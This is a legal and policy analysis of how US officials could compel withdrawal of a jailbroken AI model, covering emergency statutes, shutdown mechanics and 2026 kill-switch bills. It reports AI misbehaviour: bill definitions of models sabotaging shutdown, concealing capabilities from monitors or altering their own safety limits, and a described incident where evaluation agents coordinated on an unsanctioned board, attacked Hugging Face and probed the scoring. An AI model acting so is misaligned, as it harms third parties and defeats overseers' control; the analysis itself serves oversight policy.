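The officials may also run out of time, because Title I is temporary and Congress has to keep renewing it. Section 2004 of the latest stopgap funding law moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that law on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). If Congress does not act again, an official who receives evidence about a jailbreak on the evening of 11 December will have a few hours to use the power, and lawyers will argue about whether the order remains in force after the power expires.

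The Act could lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The group adds that Congress let several of the original powers expire permanently in 1953, including the power to requisition property, so officials could not use the Act to seize the developer's servers.

A pending bill would keep Title I until 2031 but narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit presidential control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. For a two-week withdrawal,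 the bill would add one step, declaring an emergency, and would not settle whether the Act covers a ban at all.

A company that wilfully defies an order under Title I commits a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000. Executives could go to prison for up to a year. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction, which the court can enforce through contempt.

The Act does make it easier for a company to comply with an order, because it protects the company from liability to its customers for any resulting harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists that protection among the few parts that do not expire. A developer whose business customers were threatening to sue over lost service would have good reason to want a formal order.

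### How a national emergency starts and ends

IEEPA requires a declared national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, and it lets the President declare one without anyone else's approval. To do so, the President must sign a proclamation, send it to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. The President must also name the statutes whose powers he intends to use.

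An emergency can end in three ways. The President can end it. It also ends automatically after a year unless he publishes a notice renewing it. Presidents now routinely renew emergencies, and the one over Iran, which began in November 1979, has been in force for more than 45 years. Congress can also end an emergency by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the President's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change legal rights in this way. Two years later, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. If the President objects, ending an emergency now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared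 at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the 286 votes it needed to override him, with 248.

### Foreign threats and foreign property

Presidents mostly use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account or forbidding Americans to trade with a hostile government. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President may then regulate or prohibit many dealings, including the use and transfer of property, but only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

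Officials might be able to show a foreign threat. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking in April 2015, and his successors have renewed it. In June 2025, however, President Trump limited the sanctions under that emergency to foreign persons, so he would need to issue a new order to cover an American developer. He would also need evidence that the danger comes largely from abroad. A jailbreak that anyone could use, and whose discoverers are unknown, does not by itself show a foreign source.

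A foreign interest in the property is harder to show, because the model belongs to an American company and runs on American servers. Officials could point to two groups of foreigners with some stake in the model.

A foreign subscriber who has paid for a month of service has a contractual claim against the developer, and a court could well call that an interest in property. The Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services". But this argument covers only the foreign subscriber's account. An American user has a separate contract with the developer, and no foreigner has any interest in it.

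The best precedent for applying IEEPA to an American developer is *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002). The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Illinois charity, which objected that it was an American corporation. A federal appeals court upheld the freeze because the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad. American companies are therefore not automatically safe from IEEPA. But the court's reasoning applies less clearly to the developer in the running case, which serves mostly Americans, than to a charity that existed to spend its money overseas.

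**Foreign investors.** If foreign funds own 5 percent of the developer's shares, they own those shares but not the company's assets, under the ordinary rule that the Supreme Court repeated in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Similarly, the Treasury normally treats a company's property as frozen only if sanctioned people own at least half of the company. If any foreign shareholding were enough to bring a company under these powers, a President who had declared an emergency could close almost every large listed company in the country.

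### The exemption for information

Even where there is a foreign interest, IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The exemption covers books, films, photographs and news feeds, but excludes some items already under export control for security reasons.

Courts applied this exemption in the closest precedent for a withdrawal order under IEEPA. In August 2020 President Trump used the Act against TikTok, a video app. Its Chinese owner provided the foreign interest that is missing here. The Commerce Department then prohibited the hosting and other services that kept the app running in the United States. Two federal judges, one in Philadelphia and one in Washington, blocked the prohibitions before they took effect. They found that the prohibitions probably violated the exemption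 because people used TikTok to share videos and other information. The Biden administration dropped the effort in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

A developer would argue that a model's answers are information, just as dance videos are. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June export order, made a similar argument in its complaint, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government could reply that the Treasury's rules protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, whereas a model writes each answer on request. But the statute contains no such condition, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes in 2024. The government would do better to argue that working attack code falls under the exception for security controls, though this would justify blocking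 only some answers and not the rest of the service.

The exemption and the property requirement together make it difficult for officials to use IEEPA to order a model withdrawn. When a user in Lyon asks the model a question, IEEPA may cover the transaction, but the answer is an export of information, so the exemption may apply. When the user is in Ohio, nothing crosses a border, so the exemption may not apply, but IEEPA gives officials no power over the exchange.

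### What the tariff decision adds

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not authorize the President's tariffs. Rozenshtein cites the ruling as an example of the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by ordinary methods of interpretation.

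The *Learning Resources* decision is less of an obstacle to a withdrawal order than it may seem, because IEEPA mentions prohibiting things but does not mention tariffs. But officials would have to extend the statute from property in which a foreigner has an interest to a service that one American company provides to other Americans. After *Learning Resources*, a court is unlikely to accept that without clearer words from Congress.

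### Section 706 and the data centre

Section 706 comes closest to explicitly authorizing a shutdown, because it lets the President close communications facilities. It is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, so Bullock and colleagues call it section 606. It grants separate powers over radio and wire communications, with very different conditions for using each.

The President can easily invoke the radio power by proclaiming a war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency. He may then close any radio station, along with any device that emits electromagnetic radiation and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the navigational language in 1951, when it feared that Soviet bombers would find American cities by following their radio signals. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the devices covered might include computers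 and servers. Every server does emit some radiation, but a bomber crew could not use it to navigate.

The President could close mobile phone masts, which are radio stations. This would cut some people off from the chatbot, but it would also prevent them from calling an ambulance, and anyone with a cable connection could still use the jailbreak.

The wire power is much closer to what the officials want. Congress added it in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. It lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". A general emergency is not enough. The power can last until six months after the war or threat ends. Congress may end it sooner by a resolution that does not need the President's signature, but that safeguard is doubtful after *Chadha*.

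Whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication depends on the definition in the Communications Act of 1934. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, and includes all the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission". The government could argue that a data centre qualifies because a model's answers leave it by cable, which makes it the place where the transmission starts.

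The developer would argue that producing an answer is different from sending it. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission's authority under similar language did not extend to what a television does with a programme after receiving it. By the same reasoning, a processor computing an answer is not yet transmitting anything.

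The developer is probably right about the processors, but the officials have the better argument about the routers and cables that connect the building to the internet. These are plainly facilities for wire communication, and closing them would cut off the model just as effectively.

President Roosevelt used section 706 during the Second World War to let officials control or close radio and wire facilities. No President has used it to shut down an internet service, although the idea is not new. In 2010, the Senate committee led by Joseph Lieberman defended a cybersecurity bill partly by arguing that the bill would be more precise than section 706.

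### Why these powers are so broad

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for whole industries and section 706 of the Communications Act for whole networks. Deciding how much copper the country's factories may use doesn't require testing one brand of wire, so these statutes have no equivalent of the defect tests in recall law. The President can generally act if he "deems" it necessary.

None of the three statutes requires officials to test the jailbreak, try a narrower fix first or allow the model back into service once the company has repaired it. An allocation order needs an end date, but the department may issue another order. An emergency declaration also gives the President access to more than a hundred other statutory powers, most of them unrelated to AI, as long as he names the ones he wants to use. A future President who disliked what a chatbot said about him could use the same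 statutes and make the same unexplained judgement about national security.

Courts provide some protection against the use of emergency powers. They seldom question whether an emergency exists, but they do ask whether the statute covers what the President did, and sometimes whether his stated reason was the real one. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the California judge who ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic found that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism and that there was no credible threat. But the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon a month later, so a developer cannot count on such scrutiny.

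### The three statutes in the running case

The table compares the three statutes on the facts of the running case, and divides section 706 into its two powers.

| Power | What the President must do first | Would an order cover American users? | Main legal weakness | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, allocation order | Judge that the order promotes national defence | Yes | The Act is about supply, and nothing is in short supply | $10,000 and a year in prison |
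| IEEPA | Declare an emergency over a foreign threat | Only if a foreigner has an interest in the property | No such interest, and an exemption for information | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Section 706, radio | Proclaim an emergency | Only those who connect by radio | Servers are not navigational aids | $5,000 for a company; a year in prison for an individual |
| Section 706, wire | Proclaim a war or threat of war | Yes | No threat of war | $5,000 for a company; a year in prison for an individual |

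The Defense Production Act is the strongest of the three. It applies to American companies serving American customers, does not require a foreign enemy, and defines national defence to include protecting infrastructure such as water systems. The Commerce Department's rules include a type of order for making a company stop. The President could decide on Friday night that protecting the utilities requires a two-week directive, and the department could send it by Sunday.

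Rozenshtein expects a developer that resists such an order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. The company here might keep serving the model because the fine is small, although its executives would have to consider the risk of a year in prison. The government would then have to ask a judge for an injunction, much as it would under the FTC Act, and explain what it was allocating. The government would probably lose, but a judge worried about the water supply might leave the directive in force for a few days while considering the question.

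The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the government's second-best option, after export controls. Its penalties are as severe as those for export-control violations, and a company that received an order might comply before challenging it. The government would have a serious case for cutting off foreign users if it could link the jailbreak to hackers abroad. It would have almost no case for cutting off American users, since it lost the TikTok rulings on much stronger facts. An IEEPA order would therefore achieve little that the Secretary of Commerce could not achieve with an export-control letter.

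On the present evidence, section 706 of the Communications Act ranks last among the emergency powers the President might use to order a withdrawal. Its power over radio does not apply to servers. Its power over wire communications requires the President to proclaim a war or threat of war, which he could not honestly do over a faulty safeguard in a chatbot.

That would change if intelligence showed that a hostile state was preparing to use the jailbreak against American water systems. Judges have been very reluctant to second-guess a President about the risk of war, and the wire power then expressly authorizes closing facilities. Section 706 would become the strongest of the three powers, but also the clumsiest, because the President would have to announce a threat of war to take one model offline. If the developer rented space in a cloud company's data centre, closing the building's connections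 would cut off every other customer there. The developer could also move the model to another data centre, which the President would then have to close too.

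## Carrying out a withdrawal: what can be switched off and what depends on it

Closing a data centre to stop a model also cuts off everyone else who uses the building. The developer can stop the model far more precisely, because it controls the software that selects which model answers each request. Suppose that, in the running case, one of the legal routes has produced a valid order to withdraw the model, and the developer accepts it on Monday evening.

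Researchers had planned for the withdrawal of deployed models years before a government forced one. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams borrowed methods from cybersecurity to work out what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. They sorted the possible responses, which they called deployment corrections, into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting what it can do, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. They expected developers to make these decisions themselves, but a company that obeys a government order has to do much the same work.

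### Switching off a hosted model

The developer first has to stop the model from answering requests. People reach the model through the developer's app or its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can make its servers refuse both kinds of request without closing anyone's account. It must also stop work in progress, since an AI agent may continue for hours after its user's last instruction. Finally, it must disable any customised versions that business customers have trained from the model.

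OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request from the jobs it covers until it works again.

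The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's internal research systems, not to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services have a more centralised design and that it can already take a deployed model down, but 凤凰网 does not report how long that would take.

Deciding to comply will probably take much longer than switching the model off. If 200 million users each send ten requests a day, the model gives about 800,000 answers in 35 seconds. If managers argue for three hours first, it gives 250 million in that time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted companies to settle in advance who may order a shutdown. In one of their invented scenarios, a model misbehaves in the early morning while the chief executive is asleep, and the security team's leader shuts it down by following a written plan.

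Cloud companies often sell access to a developer's model from their own data centres, so some copies may run outside the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to record who has access, how they get it, and where each copy runs, and to allow for a sudden shutdown in their contracts. Without such records, a developer could switch off its own service and learn days later that a cloud company was still selling access to the model. Officials can reduce that risk by naming the cloud companies in the order.

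The developer should normally keep the weights, though destroying them might suit a model that nobody can make safe. Here the engineers need them to reproduce the jailbreak and test a repair. They also need the logs of what users asked and what the model answered, which may show whether anyone has already used the jailbreak against a real utility. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. If the developer in the running case deletes its logs after 30 days, some of the evidence will be lost during a long withdrawal, so the order should require the company to stop deleting them.

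Customers then need a replacement, usually an earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first, because an emergency service may have to switch to ordinary software or human staff. But the earlier model may have the same weakness. Engineers should try the jailbreak on it before moving 200 million people to it, and withdraw it too if the jailbreak works.

Finally, the developer has to prove that it has finished. Officials can check the public service by opening accounts and sending requests. They can't see private servers, so the developer would have to give them a list of every place the model ran, logs showing that requests had stopped, and written confirmation from each cloud company. A central system like Control Room would make the list more credible because it already tracks jobs as they run, but a list of known copies can't prove that no others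 exist.

### Milder measures

A developer can often reduce a danger without withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggested setting a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown, so that a false alarm would do less harm. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), also places the measures on a spectrum and adds that they work only if the company has set thresholds and keeps monitoring the model.

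| Measure | When it may be enough | Why it may fail in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the service by capping each user's requests | The harm depends on volume, as with mass phishing emails | An attacker may need only a few answers |
| Disabling one capability, such as writing attack code | The danger is narrow and a filter can recognise it | The jailbreak already gets past the existing safeguards |
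| Serving only vetted users | Attackers cannot easily pose as known customers | Almost all of the 200 million users lose access |
| Setting a deadline to fix the fault | Few people know the jailbreak and nobody is using it | An attack may come before the deadline |

The developer could add a filter trained on the particular jailbreak without changing the rest of the service. Such a filter might block a jailbreak that the older safeguards missed. Anthropic's new classifier did so in June, although it also blocked more harmless requests.

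Vetting works only if the developer knows who its users are. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June because, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, its privacy-minded design meant it did not collect that information. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but shuts it down completely because attackers could hack even their accounts.

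The case for a deadline comes from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to repair it. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes the same procedure for jailbreaks. The government would tell the company about the jailbreak privately, the company would have a fixed period to fix its safeguards and verify the repair, and regulators would escalate only if the repair failed.

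In the running case, a two-day deadline would be reasonable if the company immediately blocked questions about industrial control systems. The officials would have good grounds for full withdrawal if a joint test still produced working attacks despite the block, or if the logs showed that somebody had already used the jailbreak against a utility.

### What the June shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", all of whom lost access to it until 1 July. The small group of partners with access to Mythos 5 lost that too. These were Anthropic's newest and most capable models, and everyone could still use its older ones.

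Reports of harm are less detailed than reports of disruption. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites British lawmakers as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, but mentions no delayed treatment and gives no figure for lost revenue. No court tested Legion LegalTech's claim of existential harm.

Allied governments also lost access. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. However, Mythos 5 was only three days old, so they were probably relying on an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

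Fable 5 was just as new, so what happened in June is a poor guide to how disruptive it would be to withdraw an established model. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues made the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. Few businesses had built anything on either. A model that has been in service for a year may be built into thousands of other companies' products, some of which would stop working without it.

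The Commerce Department's second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted US institutions, with each organisation approved as a whole. Maldonado treats this as proof that the government had narrower options than a global shutdown. That is right for Mythos 5, and officials could have put the list in their first letter. But the list suited Mythos 5 because Anthropic had offered that model only to selected partners from the start. The list did not help the public users of Fable 5. In the running case, 100 institutions with 10,000 users each would make up 0.5% of the model's users.

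The larger harms commentators describe are still predictions. Maldonado expects careful buyers to become less productive as they split their work among several vendors and hesitate to build American models into critical operations. She also expects foreign customers to turn to Chinese open-weight models. Just Security reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Chamberlain Hrdlicka advises organisations to identify which tasks depend on a single model and confirm that a substitute exists.

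Customers who follow that advice will pay more in ordinary times, but the next withdrawal will hurt them less. A more worrying prediction is that companies will share less about weaknesses in their models if disclosure leads to a recall. The June order reportedly began with a warning from one of Anthropic's own partners, and without such warnings officials would learn about jailbreaks later.

### Open-weight models

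Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it without the developer. If 50,000 people have downloaded it, an order to the developer leaves 50,000 working copies, and each owner can make more or train the safeguards out. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because its proposed restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The same problem arises if someone steals a hosted model's weights, so the developer must keep guarding them after withdrawing the model.

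An order could still make an open-weight model harder to get and use, if the law behind it covered the companies that host and run the model. American sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face, could delete them, which would end downloads from those sites. Cloud companies could stop offering the model as a ready-made service, which would limit access to the largest models because few people own the expensive computers needed to run them. The developer could shut down its own hosted version and withhold later versions.

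These steps would stop many casual users but very few capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service would already have a copy and the computers to run it. Maldonado therefore argues that any evaluation of open-weight models should happen before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

### When rivals have the same capability

Developers of hosted models can cite this limit to argue against withdrawing their own. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the public models with the same capability. Maldonado argues that if this is true, the restriction did not improve security and pushed users towards models that no US authority can repair or switch off. Before the government restricts an American hosted model, she would require it to show that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems.

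The existence of a rival model is a strong argument against withdrawal when the rival is equally useful and free to download. An attacker can then switch to it within a day, while millions of harmless users lose a service. The argument is weaker when the rival is hosted by another American company, because officials can ask or order that company to act too. If a rival's existence were always a sufficient defence, two developers whose models had the same dangerous fault could each point to the other's model and keep their own online. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a developer instead warning its competitors, who then meet to decide whether to withdraw their models too.

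The comparison also has to cover the whole task. Two models may be equally good at finding a minor flaw in code but differ greatly in their ability to produce a working attack on a water utility, which is far harder. An attacker may need weeks of practice with a rival model to get the same result, which could be long enough for utilities to make repairs.

Officials should therefore run the same test on the leading open-weight and foreign models before ordering a withdrawal. They could test perhaps five over a weekend. They should not require proof that no model anywhere has the capability, because nobody could supply it in time. If one of the five produced the same attacks as easily, officials would do better to spend the following week protecting the utilities.

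### AI systems the military depends on

The model in the running case may have military users, to whom different instructions apply. On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the condition is "without prior approval".

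The clause grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises it as a demand for no "kill switches". Just Security observes that a week later the government made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States. *Harden It or Ship It?*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, argues that the memorandum and the June executive order on AI security also give companies and agencies competing instructions.

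The memorandum creates less legal conflict with a withdrawal order than it appears to. It instructs agencies and affects companies only through their contracts, and section 7 leaves the legal powers of other agencies intact. A company that switches off a model because the Commerce Department ordered it to is acting with the government's knowledge and, arguably, its approval. A Pentagon contract might still require the Pentagon's consent, so officials should get that consent before sending the order or exempt military systems from it.

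The practical conflict is harder to resolve, because the clause forbids companies from having the capability, not just from using it. An agency could satisfy the clause by running its own copy of the model on government servers. That copy would stay on when the developer closed the public service. This is acceptable if the danger comes from the public misusing the model, but much less so if the model itself behaves dangerously, because the developer could not stop the agency's copy.

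If the military instead shares the developer's ordinary servers, the clause could delay an emergency shutdown, because a security team that found a fault overnight would need government approval before acting, at least for military users. Moving those users to an earlier model or adding a strict filter might also count as a material modification.

The memorandum's penalties leave some room for emergencies. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against its policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. One good-faith shutdown would probably not qualify as a pattern, though a particular contract could be stricter. Agencies are also to bring in models from several vendors, and a unit with a second model ready can more easily do without the first.

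On Monday evening, then, the developer in the running case could close the public service at once and leave any separate military copy running until the Pentagon decided what to do with it. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model would remove that option unless Congress exempted military systems.

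## Writing the missing power into law: the bills of 2026 and the arguments over them

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose such a requirement, with no exemption for military systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Several other proposals would create a federal power to block or withdraw AI models, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

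### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The text, which Rep. Lieu's office published as the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
2. It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

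A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model might also qualify, which would help officials reach copies outside the developer's own servers. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would update the definitions every year.

The revenue condition may exclude new models. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model launched in June would not meet the condition, because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. On that reading, Fable 5, which was three days old when the Commerce Department acted, would have been exempt. The government would reply that the phrase means all of a company's large models together. The department could settle the meaning by rule, but until it did, a developer could raise this defence for its newest and least familiar model.

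The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
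- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires harm, and none counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident and can range from suspending particular accounts to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports the order to Congress.

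The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it. A company that repaired its model on the tenth day would have no right to a new decision from the department.

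A developer that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine is roughly 15 percent of that. If the model alone brought in $60 million a day, the company would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. For a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, the same fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue.

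The bill has no criminal penalty. Its stronger remedy against a large developer is a lawsuit by the Attorney General, because fines for contempt of court have no such cap.

### Testing the bill on three cases

The bill's clause on orders requires a covered incident, and none has occurred in the running case because nobody has used the jailbreak against a water utility. A supporter's statement published by Rep. Lieu's office describes the bill more broadly, as letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, the words "credible risk" appear only among the things the department must consider when it writes rules about companies' shutdown capabilities.

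The officials' best argument would rest on the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a model behaving contrary to its developer's instruction "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". Suppose the company's logs show that one real user has obtained code for attacking a water utility. Officials could argue that this meets the definition because the developer had told the model to refuse, the model did not, and the definition doesn't require any damage.

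The developer would argue that the model was serving the user's goal, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. The bill's text favors the officials, because the test is only whether the developer or operator intended the goal. The officials would still need the logs, which the department could subpoena. If no real user was involved, they would have to wait until one was.

The same difficulty arises with Fable 5, because the reported jailbreak came from Amazon's researchers and Anthropic could have called it structured testing. If the officials' real worry was that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, the bill would not have helped them either, because unauthorised access by people is not one of its four kinds of incident.

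The third case is the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the attacker was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt complex attacks in order to measure their hacking ability. The evaluator METR later found, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

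OpenAI could argue that the bill excludes all of this, because the agents had been told to hack as part of a structured test. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so a badly contained test still counts. The exclusion also has a sound policy reason, since companies would look for dangerous behaviour less often if doing so could bring a shutdown order.

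The government could reply that the exclusion covers only what happens inside a test. Hugging Face was not part of one, so the agents were acting outside the testing once they reached its computers, regardless of what had started them off. The government could also point out that OpenAI had not given the agents the goal of working together to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The government has the better reading, since an exclusion for testing makes little sense when the victim never agreed to be tested. But the text is unclear enough that a developer could litigate. Rep. Lieu cited the attack in support of the bill, according to a news report on his office's website. That is weak evidence of what the text means, because the published draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Limiting the exclusion to tests that stay within a controlled environment would remove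 the doubt.

Even under the government's reading, the order would have to be proportionate. If the danger came from the way OpenAI ran its tests, officials could justify stopping the tests more easily than shutting down ChatGPT.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A second bill introduced on 23 July would have given the officials in the running case much more authority. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the sponsor of H.R. 9925, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. Most of the bill, Rep. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), concerns transparency, audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including a model the developer uses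 only internally.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by giving help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available". The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if nobody has suffered any harm yet.

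An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which binds the developer as soon as it arrives. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order.
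3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on a written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed. A developer that defies an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one could face up to 10 years in prison. A judge must enforce the order without asking the government to prove irreparable harm. The order also binds anyone, such as a cloud company, who knowingly helps the developer break it.

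Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could order the model in the running case offline for every American user on Friday night. Officials would have to argue that an attack on a city's water could seriously injure more than 50 people, which is plausible. The company would say that rival models give the same help, but the bill partly limits that defence. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival chatbot's answer would not count. The company could still argue that a free open-weight model makes the help "publicly available".

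The main doubt is whether the bill would cover the model. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so the number of dangerous models below the threshold could grow each year. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, proposes letting officials lower the threshold.

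A developer would object most to the limits on judicial review. No court may review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill too it could have ended before any judge considered the evidence.

The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order. If part of the case rests on secret intelligence about hackers, officials must either disclose it to the developer or argue the case at the hearing without it.

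Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but an official who instead cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as the Commerce Department did in June, could say that section 8 did not apply. Officials could therefore have more freedom to improvise orders against a lesser danger than against a catastrophic one.

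Another weakness, according to the Canary Institute's analysis, is that the Secretary might not learn of a danger. Independent auditors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, have to retain them. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents to a new under secretary, but the bill gives that official no duty to pass the reports on, no power to subpoena documents and no budget.

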